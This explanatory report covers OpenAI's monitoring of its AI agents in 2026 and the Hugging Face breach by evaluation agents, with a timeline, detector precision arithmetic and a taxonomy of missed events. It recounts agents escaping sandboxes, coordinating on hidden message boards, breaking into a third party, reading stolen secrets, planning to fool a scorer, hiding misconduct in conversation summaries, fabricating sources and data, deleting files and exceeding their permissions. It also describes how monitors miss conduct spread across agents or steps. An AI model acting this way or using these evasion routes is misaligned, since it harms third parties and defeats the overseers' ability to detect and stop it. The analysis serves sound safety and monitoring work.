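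OpenAI then replayed a small set of environments in which the model had previously misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one miss, the model started a second coding agent with fewer restrictions than the job required. In another, it explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines. In a third, it tried to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out.

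The last example makes the "low severity" label less reassuring. The command did no damage because the machine was already stuck, and a reviewer that graded the attempt instead of the result might well have rated it more severe. OpenAI gives no detection rate for the replay. It also warns that the model doesn't always repeat the same actions, partly by chance and partly because the reconstructed environments are imperfect. Since the environments came from known incidents, the replay can't show how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure.

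OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi credits OpenAI for taking the model down but argues that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". This objection applies to the whole method of learning from deployment, including monitors if their designers update them only to catch the latest kind of incident.

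### One reviewer for every session

OpenAI had been running a reviewer model on its internal coding agents before this episode, and described it publicly in March 2026. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review written with the help of an AI model, gives the fullest summary. The reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning setting. It read each session within 30 minutes of the session's end, including the messages, chains of thought, tool calls and results. It sorted suspicious sessions by type and severity and passed them to OpenAI's safety and security teams.

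Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. None from real use reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for cases such as an agent coherently pursuing a hidden plan. SecurityBrief New Zealand gives the same figures and adds that many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI's own staff testing the system.

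A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a team can read. But the count is a poor measure of how much misconduct there was. According to miclchen, OpenAI classed behaviours such as deception and getting round restrictions as "common", which meant common among the problems found but still under 1% of traffic. One per cent of 20 million sessions would be 200,000, so the severity threshold greatly affects how much people see.

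OpenAI said it couldn't confidently estimate how much the reviewer missed in real traffic. The reviewer did flag every session that employees had reported on their own, which is good evidence that it catches conduct obvious enough for employees to notice. It also got a perfect score in a test where agents tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI called that test unrealistically easy for the reviewer in many ways.

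Coverage, the share of activity that the monitor receives, was above 99.9% for internal coding traffic. The traffic it missed came mostly from unusual or local set-ups. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI models, later examined the monitoring in July and August. They found that about 10% of the coding traffic due for review may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the system skipped the points at which a long conversation is condensed. The two figures cover different periods and may also measure different things, since some of the contents of a monitored session may never reach the reviewer.

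Another problem was that review began only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent on a long task could work for many hours before anything read its trajectory.

### Ten bad sessions in a million

Bad sessions are rare, so a single good reviewer that reads every session will raise far more false alerts than true ones, even if it very rarely mistakes an innocent session for a bad one. Better reading only partly solves this problem.

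Judging a detector requires three measures. Recall is the share of bad sessions that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent sessions that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct.

If 10 of 1,000,000 sessions are bad, a detector with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags 9 of the bad sessions and about 1,000 of the innocent ones. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 alerts are right, a precision of about 0.9%. If a person needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes about 168 hours.

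A second stage could then examine only the alerts and keep, for example, 95% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones.

| | Bad sessions flagged, of 10 | Innocent sessions flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9 | about 1,000 | about 0.9% | 90% |
| Both stages | 8.55 on average | about 20 | about 30% | 85.5% |

The remaining alerts take less than five hours to read, and nearly a third of them are correct. Recall falls slightly, from 0.90 to 0.855 (0.90 × 0.95), and the second stage can't recover the session that the first one missed.

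The result assumes that the two stages err independently. If the designer measured the second stage's 95% and 2% on ordinary sessions, those rates may not hold in practice, because the second stage sees only sessions that have already set off the first. If a harmless security exercise looks like an attack to the first reviewer, it will probably look like one to a second reviewer that reads the same transcript with similar instructions. In the worst case, the second stage keeps all 1,000 false alerts and precision stays at about 0.9%. Overlapping mistakes would harm recall less, leaving it between 85.5% and 90%, because a second stage that misses the same attacks as the first would discard few of the ones the first caught.

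Precision also depends on how common the misconduct is. With 1,000 bad sessions in the million instead of 10, the first stage alone would produce 900 true alerts and 999 false ones, a precision of 47%. A detector can therefore look precise on a test set full of misconduct and still produce mostly false alerts in deployment. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking, meaning cheating to get a good score, in agent logs. The article also gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. The same detector would be less precise on a company's own traffic if cheating were rarer there than in that calculation.

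### Probes, reviewers, investigators, people

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system of this kind, with four layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. The early layers examine a lot of traffic using little computing time, and the later ones use more computing time on fewer cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains how a session moves through the layers.

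Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI tunes them for high recall and accepts the false alarms, which makes sense because later layers can discard a false alarm but can't catch misconduct in traffic they never see. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic the probes clear, because it is still studying whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

That sample adds very little recall. If the probes caught 8 of our 10 bad sessions, the other two would each have a 5% chance of being sampled, which raises the expected total from 8 to 8.1. The sample is useful mainly for estimating how many bad sessions the probes miss, since each miss found in it suggests about 20 in the traffic as a whole. But if the probes miss two bad sessions in every million, the sample would include one only about once in every ten million sessions, and the reviewer would still have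 to recognise it. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of measuring alignment that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

Internal coding traffic and the training runs of the most advanced models skip the probes and go to layer 1, a reviewer model. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations in the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It now runs on this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work, which addresses the gap that METR and Redwood found. OpenAI is also moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, so that review doesn't have to wait for a long turn to end.

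If the reviewer flags something, layer 2 passes the case to an investigating agent. This agent can read the available history from before the conversation was condensed, reconstruct the order of events, and run code in an isolated environment to test its explanation. OpenAI uses one version to look for security incidents that need someone to intervene, and another to look for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

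For sensitive work, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. Because it has evidence that the agent didn't write, its mistakes should be less like those of the earlier layers, so it should be better at removing false alerts than another reader of the same transcript. People then investigate and contain the problem, and some critical alerts automatically pause the work while they do so.

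The order of the layers may let misconduct in long plans go unnoticed. The investigating agent can see the whole history, but it starts only after the reviewer has flagged something. The reviewer sees the recent part and, according to Diario TI, has the same context the agent had when it acted. If misconduct is spread so thinly that no single stretch looks suspicious, the investigating agent, which is best equipped to notice it, may never receive the case. More frequent checks shorten the delay but don't remove this problem.

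According to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI monitors all internal coding traffic this way, as well as every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as Astra. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes similar systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which first run probes that need little compute and then send suspicious cases to a language model. Those systems are built to detect users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks, so their results don't measure how well probes detect an agent's own misconduct.

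There is some evidence that the October design works. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A replay of the July breach also produced an early alert. But Diario TI notes that OpenAI published no detection rates, so nobody outside the company can fill in the table above with real numbers. OpenAI did say that reviewers built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models, partly because it had tuned the instructions for Sol.

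A verdict from these monitors doesn't change the reward a model receives in training. If OpenAI lowered the reward whenever a chain of thought revealed misconduct, the model might learn to continue the misconduct without revealing it, and OpenAI says it has seen this happen. It therefore keeps the flagged example in the training data with its reward unchanged. This protects the evidence reviewers need, but it means that training sometimes rewards flagged conduct.

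OpenAI gives customers a reduced version of its monitoring. For some outside uses of its most capable models, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can send alerts to their own security staff. The system doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. According to Diario TI, the monitor may have less context to read where OpenAI has promised not to retain a customer's data.

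## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: what was seen and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff and security tools had detected signs of trouble since late May, but the company did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Most of what outsiders know comes from two documents published on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the events back to the spring, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how the agents behaved during the week of the attack.

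The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks are probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It relied on the sandbox to contain them.

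The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install code libraries from Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many agents used it at the same time, so it connected the agents both to the internet and to each other.

### The timeline

All times are in UTC. The last column refers to the six parts of a monitoring chain: sensor, record, detector, alert, responder and means of stopping.

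| Date | Event | What worked and what failed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file | Artifactory kept a record; OpenAI reports no alert |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; an OpenAI team notices disallowed internet access and message-board activity | People detected the problem; the news didn't reach the leaders who later needed it |
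| 27 June | A security tool reports a port sweep; the run continues | Sensor, detector and alert worked; responders found the cause but saw no need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent traffic brings Artifactory down; an alert follows and OpenAI takes the server offline | The whole chain worked, but responders understood only part of the problem |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | No new signal |
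| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | Records survived; OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, obtaining its internal data for the first time on 11 July at 04:38 | Hugging Face's own monitoring worked; OpenAI reports no alert |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | An outside report reached OpenAI, which didn't yet connect it with its own agents |
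| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool reports unusual identity activity | Sensor, detector and alert worked |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets | Responders had not yet stopped the runs |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym | The means of stopping came into use 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert |

The alert that led to the shutdown came about eleven and a half days after agents reached the internet on 8 July, and a little over eight days after the first disclosure of Hugging Face data. Agents had also reached the internet on 26 May, almost 54 days before the alert, but OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in between, so counting from 8 July gives the fairer measure of how long this escape went undetected.

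### A message board in May

An agent in a training run left the note of 12 May because its task depended on a protein database file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and wrote "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" to Artifactory. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own.

The agents wrote the notes using a shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, which also let them write files. The notes were hard to catch because each was a permitted action by a permitted account, and because many agents shared that account, an identity log alone couldn't have shown which agent wrote what.

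By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make Artifactory send web requests for them, partly using information from the notes. Around the same time, an internal team observed instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. This was OpenAI's best early warning, because it covered both things that later made the attack possible. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom it told, but no alert reached anyone with the authority and context to act on it.

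### The port sweep and the outage

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services answer. Responders traced the sweep to the evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

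The detection was good, but the decision that followed was bad. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. One possible reason is that ExploitGym tasks require agents to attack software, so a port sweep during a run looks a lot like an agent doing its job. But Artifactory wasn't the target the agents had been given. Two days later, they were running their own code on it.

The run was finally halted after an accidental outage drew attention to it. The agents generated so much traffic that Artifactory became unavailable late on 4 July, and an alert brought in incident responders on 5 July. The responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes that showed the agents had taken over the service. If the agents had generated less traffic, the server might have stayed up and the takeover might have continued.

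OpenAI repaired the server quickly and thoroughly. It took the compromised server offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used to become administrators and removed the shared login from new workloads. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI also reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog.

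But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. A team had seen the board in late May, and the 27 June responders had identified it only eight days earlier. The leaders therefore treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired it, when they also faced a group of agents that had learned to cooperate and get onto the internet.

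Rebuilding the server couldn't change what the agents had learned. The research model behind most of the later attack had been trained while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of its training runs and found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings as training went on, and sometimes earned rewards for it. OpenAI allowed evaluations to resume on 7 July. The first runs in METR's data began at about 21:00, and agents were on the internet about three hours later.

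### The attack

This time the agents got out through different flaws in Artifactory, and they wrote their messages in folder names instead of in files. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. About 700 of those that did took part in the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

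About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents with impossible tasks drove much of the activity, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check whether they had found the flag through the intended weakness. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it, and some also experimented with altering their own transcripts. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

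The agents wrote openly about what they were doing. In one chain of thought in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token and called this "arguably unauthorized". A few agents refused to take part and wrote that they were refusing. A reviewer model reading these runs would have had plain evidence of the attack.

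On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data, including credentials for its production systems, and that afternoon an agent ran its own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. In all, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A monitor that took a day to report would have been too slow to prevent most of this, even if it had read everything.

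OpenAI's timeline contains no alert between 5 and 19 July, although there were events that could have triggered one. On 9 July, for example, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then bypassed them through Artifactory. Apparently nobody learned from the blocked attempt that an agent was trying to get out.

### How far METR's figures can be trusted

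Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher working with them spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received copies of the message board and the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

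The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable for this board in this week. They leave out some communication through other channels, so the true totals are probably a little higher. The copy of the board dates from 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to OpenAI's systems to edit or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did so but can't rule it out.

METR's account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain than its counts. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the transcript reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so it may have described the agents too charitably. They could not question the main research model because OpenAI had made it inaccessible.

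OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It selected and supplied the data, and it could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR states that any removal important to the conclusions is explicitly noted. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response were out of scope, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR's work is good independent evidence about the attack itself, but it can't confirm OpenAI's account of the late-May observation, the decision of 27 June or the events of 19 July, for which OpenAI is the only source.

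### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face detected the attack much sooner than the company whose agents were carrying it out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, which the company detected and analysed largely with its own AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, so it must have noticed them on about the day they first got in. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face's staff reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July.

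Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, so its response only partly explains why the attack ended. METR found that a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven it ranked as the main coordinators. It suspects that some outside process killed them, but doesn't know which one or why.

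Hugging Face's public statement gave OpenAI an outside signal, but it was of little use at first because Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, and Hugging Face's investigation found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server, though OpenAI doesn't say when. The companies combined this evidence on 20 July, after OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

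### The last five and a half hours

After 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July a security tool raised an alert about unusual requests from identities associated with Artifactory. OpenAI writes that this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the alert led the company to its own part in the breach. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the alert would presumably not have fired, and OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the attack back to it.

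The alert came at 12:03 UTC, about 5 a.m. on a Sunday at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's cloud storage for passwords and keys. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had detected the agents and raised the alert 2 hours and 40 minutes earlier. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the sensor credentials.

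The agents continued for almost three more hours. At 15:59 they gained full control of a machine that Artifactory ran on, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. At 17:00 an agent replaced part of the evaluation's equipment with something it controlled. At 17:34 an agent solved one of its assigned challenges in the intended way. Responders began to stop the runs three minutes later.

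OpenAI doesn't say how much of the 5 hours and 34 minutes the alert spent waiting for a reader and how much the responders spent investigating. The figure also covers only the time until the shutdown began. Responders removed the agents' new administrator account at 00:55 the next morning, 20 July, and in the first hours of that day they disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, then found another version still in light use and shut that down on 29 July. The responders evidently had a way to stop the work, but they had to find everything that needed stopping. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent.

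### Three separate failures

OpenAI had monitors that could read chains of thought, and it ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The coverage figure of more than 99.9% that OpenAI published in March applied only to coding traffic, so it could be accurate even though the monitors did not cover the agents attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the classifiers that block dangerous work, because they would have spoiled the measurement. A monitor that only reads and reports would not have affected the measurement, at least until someone acted on an alert.

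The second failure was an error of judgement. On 27 June the tool worked and the responders found the correct explanation, but the staff on call let the run continue. More detectors wouldn't have helped, since the responders and on-call staff already had much of the information a better detector could have given them.

The third was that information did not reach the people who needed it. The late-May team and the June responders both knew about the message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not. This probably did the most damage on 5 July, because OpenAI had already interrupted the evaluations. If its leaders had known what others in the company knew, they would have had strong grounds for keeping the evaluations off until someone understood how the agents were communicating.

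Commentators emphasize different failures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the response as the main problem, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise focuses on warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that the monitoring was inadequate and never alerted the researchers running the test. Each reading is right about a different period, because OpenAI made poor use of the signals it had until 7 July and then had no alert to respond to from 8 July until the attack was over.

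Fixing only one failure might not have prevented the breach. If the on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June without telling anyone about the board, the result could have been the same as on 5 July: a repaired server, a short pause and another escape. A chain-of-thought monitor might not have helped either, because its alerts would have gone to an organisation that had recently looked at agents using a secret message board and let them carry on.

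### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claims in its report that its production safeguards "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". It bases this claim on several tests it ran afterwards, which support the claim to different degrees.

OpenAI found that the classifiers used to screen customers' requests for dangerous cyber work would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym. METR did not study the question, but it also thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But ExploitGym consists of dangerous cyber work, so the classifiers would have flagged agents for attacking their assigned targets as well as for attacking Hugging Face. Blocking everything they flagged would have made the test impossible to run, and their alerts wouldn't have shown which agents had left their task.

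In experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary, giving the agents the harness and system prompt of a customer product could reduce their tendency to compromise systems outside their task to less than 1% of its former level. If the result holds up, it suggests that fewer agents would have misbehaved with this setup, but it does not show whether anyone would have noticed the ones that did.

In auto-review, a second model checks tool calls that need special permission before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI applied auto-review to a set of runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or what share of harmless actions auto-review would also have flagged.

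OpenAI's strongest claim is that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and a later replay of the breach also produced an early alert. But in its retrospective reviews, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitors' recall for these kinds of behaviour, so catching this incident is weak evidence that they would catch new ones. The number of false alarms also matters, because the system would have been monitoring tens of thousands of agents whose job was to attack software.

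A page by 10 July would have left time to stop the runs before agents reached Hugging Face's internal data. It is unclear whether anyone would have done so, since the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and did not lead to anything being stopped. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

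## The kinds of events monitors miss

A missed event is one that should have led to a response and didn't. The port sweep of 27 June was a miss because the run continued, even though a security tool reported the sweep and the responders explained it correctly. The break-in at Hugging Face two weeks later was also a miss, and it raised no alert at OpenAI.

This definition covers more than a detector's errors. Suppose agents do ten things in a month that someone ought to stop. Two of them happen where no monitor is running. The detector receives the other eight and flags six, and the responders dismiss one of those as a false alarm. The detector's recall is 75%, but half of the ten events got no response. A response can also come too late to count if the harm is irreversible.

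Sorting misses by cause is useful because the remedies differ. A better detector would not help with the two events outside its view, or with the one the responders dismissed. The eight causes below overlap, and a real incident often has several.

### Activity no monitor received

Sometimes the evidence never reaches a detector because the sensor is missing or switched off, or its records go somewhere else. OpenAI's July evaluations are an example. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger thezvi quotes Harry Booth, who wrote that models under evaluation run on a separate system that OpenAI doesn't monitor by default. With that default, a test can go unmonitored just because someone forgot to turn monitoring on. A monitoring gap in testing is also worse than a gap of the same size elsewhere, because tests often run with the usual safeguards lowered.

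OpenAI has disclosed that its models also went beyond their intended boundaries and reached the public internet during cyber tests run by other organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute is now building new network controls and adding real-time monitoring to its tests.

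A network log at the edge of the test environment helps here because it records an agent's traffic even if nobody connected the agent to a monitor. Comparing run counts also helps. If the computing cluster started 500 runs and the monitor received records from 480, someone should find the other 20.

### Permitted access, unintended purpose

An agent can also use its access for something the person who granted it never intended. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* summarises six incidents that OpenAI published in September. In one, an unreleased model had to list the lakes larger than 5,000,000 square metres, and it worked out the right answer with a short program. When asked for a citation from the web, it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, without the user knowing.

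The agent's job included running code and using the web, so a permission check would flag nothing. A reviewer would need both the tool-call records and the request to notice that the agent had fabricated its source.

Deletion raises the same difficulty. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, relays complaints from several developers that the model destroyed files and databases without authorisation. These are users' reports, not investigated findings. The deletions they describe resemble the one in the repair job, where the agent had every permission it needed to delete the test.

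Valid credentials can make an agent's misconduct harder to detect. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* describes an OpenAI agent that retrieved US Census Bureau data using developer credentials it had found online. The data was public, but the agent was not meant to access it that way. The bureau's log might have recorded only the use of a valid credential, while the agent's own records can show where the agent found it.

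### Harmless steps that add up

In other cases, each step would pass inspection and only the sequence is harmful. The main way to catch these cases is to monitor the whole trajectory. The incident in which OpenAI's long-running model worked its way past a scanner illustrates the need for this. However, the monitor needs the complete trajectory, and one of OpenAI's September reports describes a way that part of it can be lost.

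During training of the GPT-5.6 series, several instances of a model tried to hide mistakes or misconduct from the user by putting instructions into the summaries they wrote to replace long conversations. OpenAI discovered this on 9 July. A reviewer who began reading after the summary would see an agent following the instructions in its context, as it should. A detector can catch this only by comparing each summary with the history it replaced, so the operator must keep that history.

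### Conduct spread over several agents

Agents can act as a group in ways that no single trajectory reveals. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a German wiki, DseWiki, as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find, according to the researchers who documented the episode.

A monitor can miss activity spread across many agents, because each agent's record may show little more than an edit to a web page. Suppose a detector raises an alert when an agent makes more than 50 edits to an outside site. If 200 agents make three edits each, the site gets 600 edits and the alert never fires. To catch this, the detector would have to group events by the page, account or server that the agents share, and raise an alert when 200 supposedly separate runs all write to the same place. It can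 only do this if the operator stores the records of all those runs together.

The wiki's moderators evidently knew something was wrong, since they were deleting the pages. It is less clear what OpenAI knew. The researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from people or entities tied to known OpenAI addresses. They reasonably inferred from the timing that OpenAI's staff had probably noticed and shut the agents down.

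### Well-formed but wrong actions

Some tool calls follow every format and permission rule but are wrong for the task. For example, an agent that should look up London's weather looks up Manchester's instead. The tool accepts the city and returns a temperature, and the log records a success.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) measured how much harm such calls do and whether a lightweight monitor detects them. The agents used simulated tools, such as a calendar, a weather service and a medical records system. In some runs, Gurram's software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong one that still fitted the tool's schema, which specifies the form each argument must take. The software might change the city, pick another patient's number or move a date by 180 days. The agent received the result of the altered call and carried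 on. Gurram compared each of these runs with one where the same model did the same task without the swap.

Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the swap raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In pairs where the altered call ran without errors, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong result and repeat the call correctly.

The monitor reads only what the agent already produces and makes no calls to a language model, so it can check a run in about 7 microseconds. It has three layers:

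- Layer 1 withholds the agent's answer after the second tool error or badly formed call.
- Layer 2 logs words that express uncertainty but takes no action.
- Layer 3 withholds an answer that contains a number no tool returned.

On ordinary runs with GPT-4o-mini, layer 1 looked useful. It withheld 139 answers, and in 85% of those cases the same model had got the task wrong when it ran without the monitor, compared with an error rate of 56% across all tasks. But layer 1 fired no more often when an argument in a call had been swapped. It fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with a swapped argument (about 12 runs) and on 3.5% of the same tasks without one (about 13).

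Layer 1 counts errors, so it misses an argument that is valid but wrong, such as Manchester when the user meant another city. Layer 3 wouldn't help much either, because the temperature in the answer did come from a tool. The precision of 0.85 applies to clumsy calls and doesn't measure how the monitor handles well-formed ones.

Even the 0.85 is unreliable, because it depends on a scoring method that could accept an answer merely for sharing a word with a description of the task. Gurram later re-scored the runs with a validator that recomputes what the tools should have returned. The whole monitor had withheld answers on 186 tasks, and the new scoring showed that the unmonitored model got 100 of them wrong. Withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 errors. Some of this shortfall comes from variation between runs, but Gurram has withdrawn an earlier claim that the monitor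 reduced hallucination on every model that called tools.

A more intelligent monitor can still miss events if it reads the wrong material. Gurram also had a panel of three language models judge the final answers against the task descriptions. The panel put the effect of the swap at 2.5 percentage points, while the validator found 22. A better check would compare the argument that actually ran with the user's request and raise an alert if one has "London" and the other "Manchester". Gurram tried this in a replay, and it separated the altered runs from the clean ones, though partly because the experiment had created that mismatch. The check would also have little to compare if the user had asked about "the city where my sister lives".

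Gurram tested mostly older models, in a harness that didn't specify what form the arguments should take, so the error rates may not carry over to newer agents. But a monitor that only counts errors will probably miss valid mistakes whatever model it watches.

### Omissions

An omission is something that should have happened and didn't, such as a request for approval, a backup or a lookup. It creates no event, so a detector that waits for events has nothing to react to.

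Gurram's agents reported results from tools that had never run in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The harness was part of the cause. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no tool ran, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same message. The harness accepted the final answer and ended the run before executing the call, so the user received the result the model had predicted. The monitor couldn't detect this because it had no tool output to compare with the answer.

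OpenAI has reported a similar case outside laboratory tests with toy tools. In May it found that a model searching for earnings figures in a California county had failed to retrieve them, invented some, and presented them as data from the requested source. The model had also used an exposed key without authorisation during the search, but that was an action a detector could have caught.

To catch an omission, a detector needs a list of expected events. If the agent claims that the tests passed, the record should contain a test run, and if the agent deletes a database, the record should contain an earlier backup. This works only if the sensors were running, a point Brömme captures by distinguishing "unobserved" from "unknown" approvals. A simpler remedy in Gurram's case is for the harness to reject a final answer that comes with an unexecuted call.

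### Effects on someone else's systems

Harm can also occur on a machine whose logs the agent's operator never sees. The operator may see only an outgoing request that appears to have worked, while the owner of the other machine sees odd traffic and doesn't know whose it is.

OpenAI keeps a running account of such cases in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. One category is "agent spam", OpenAI's name for posts its models leave on other people's sites. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) adds that these posts may alter information on a site and require someone to clean up. In the agent's own log, such a post could look like a form it submitted successfully.

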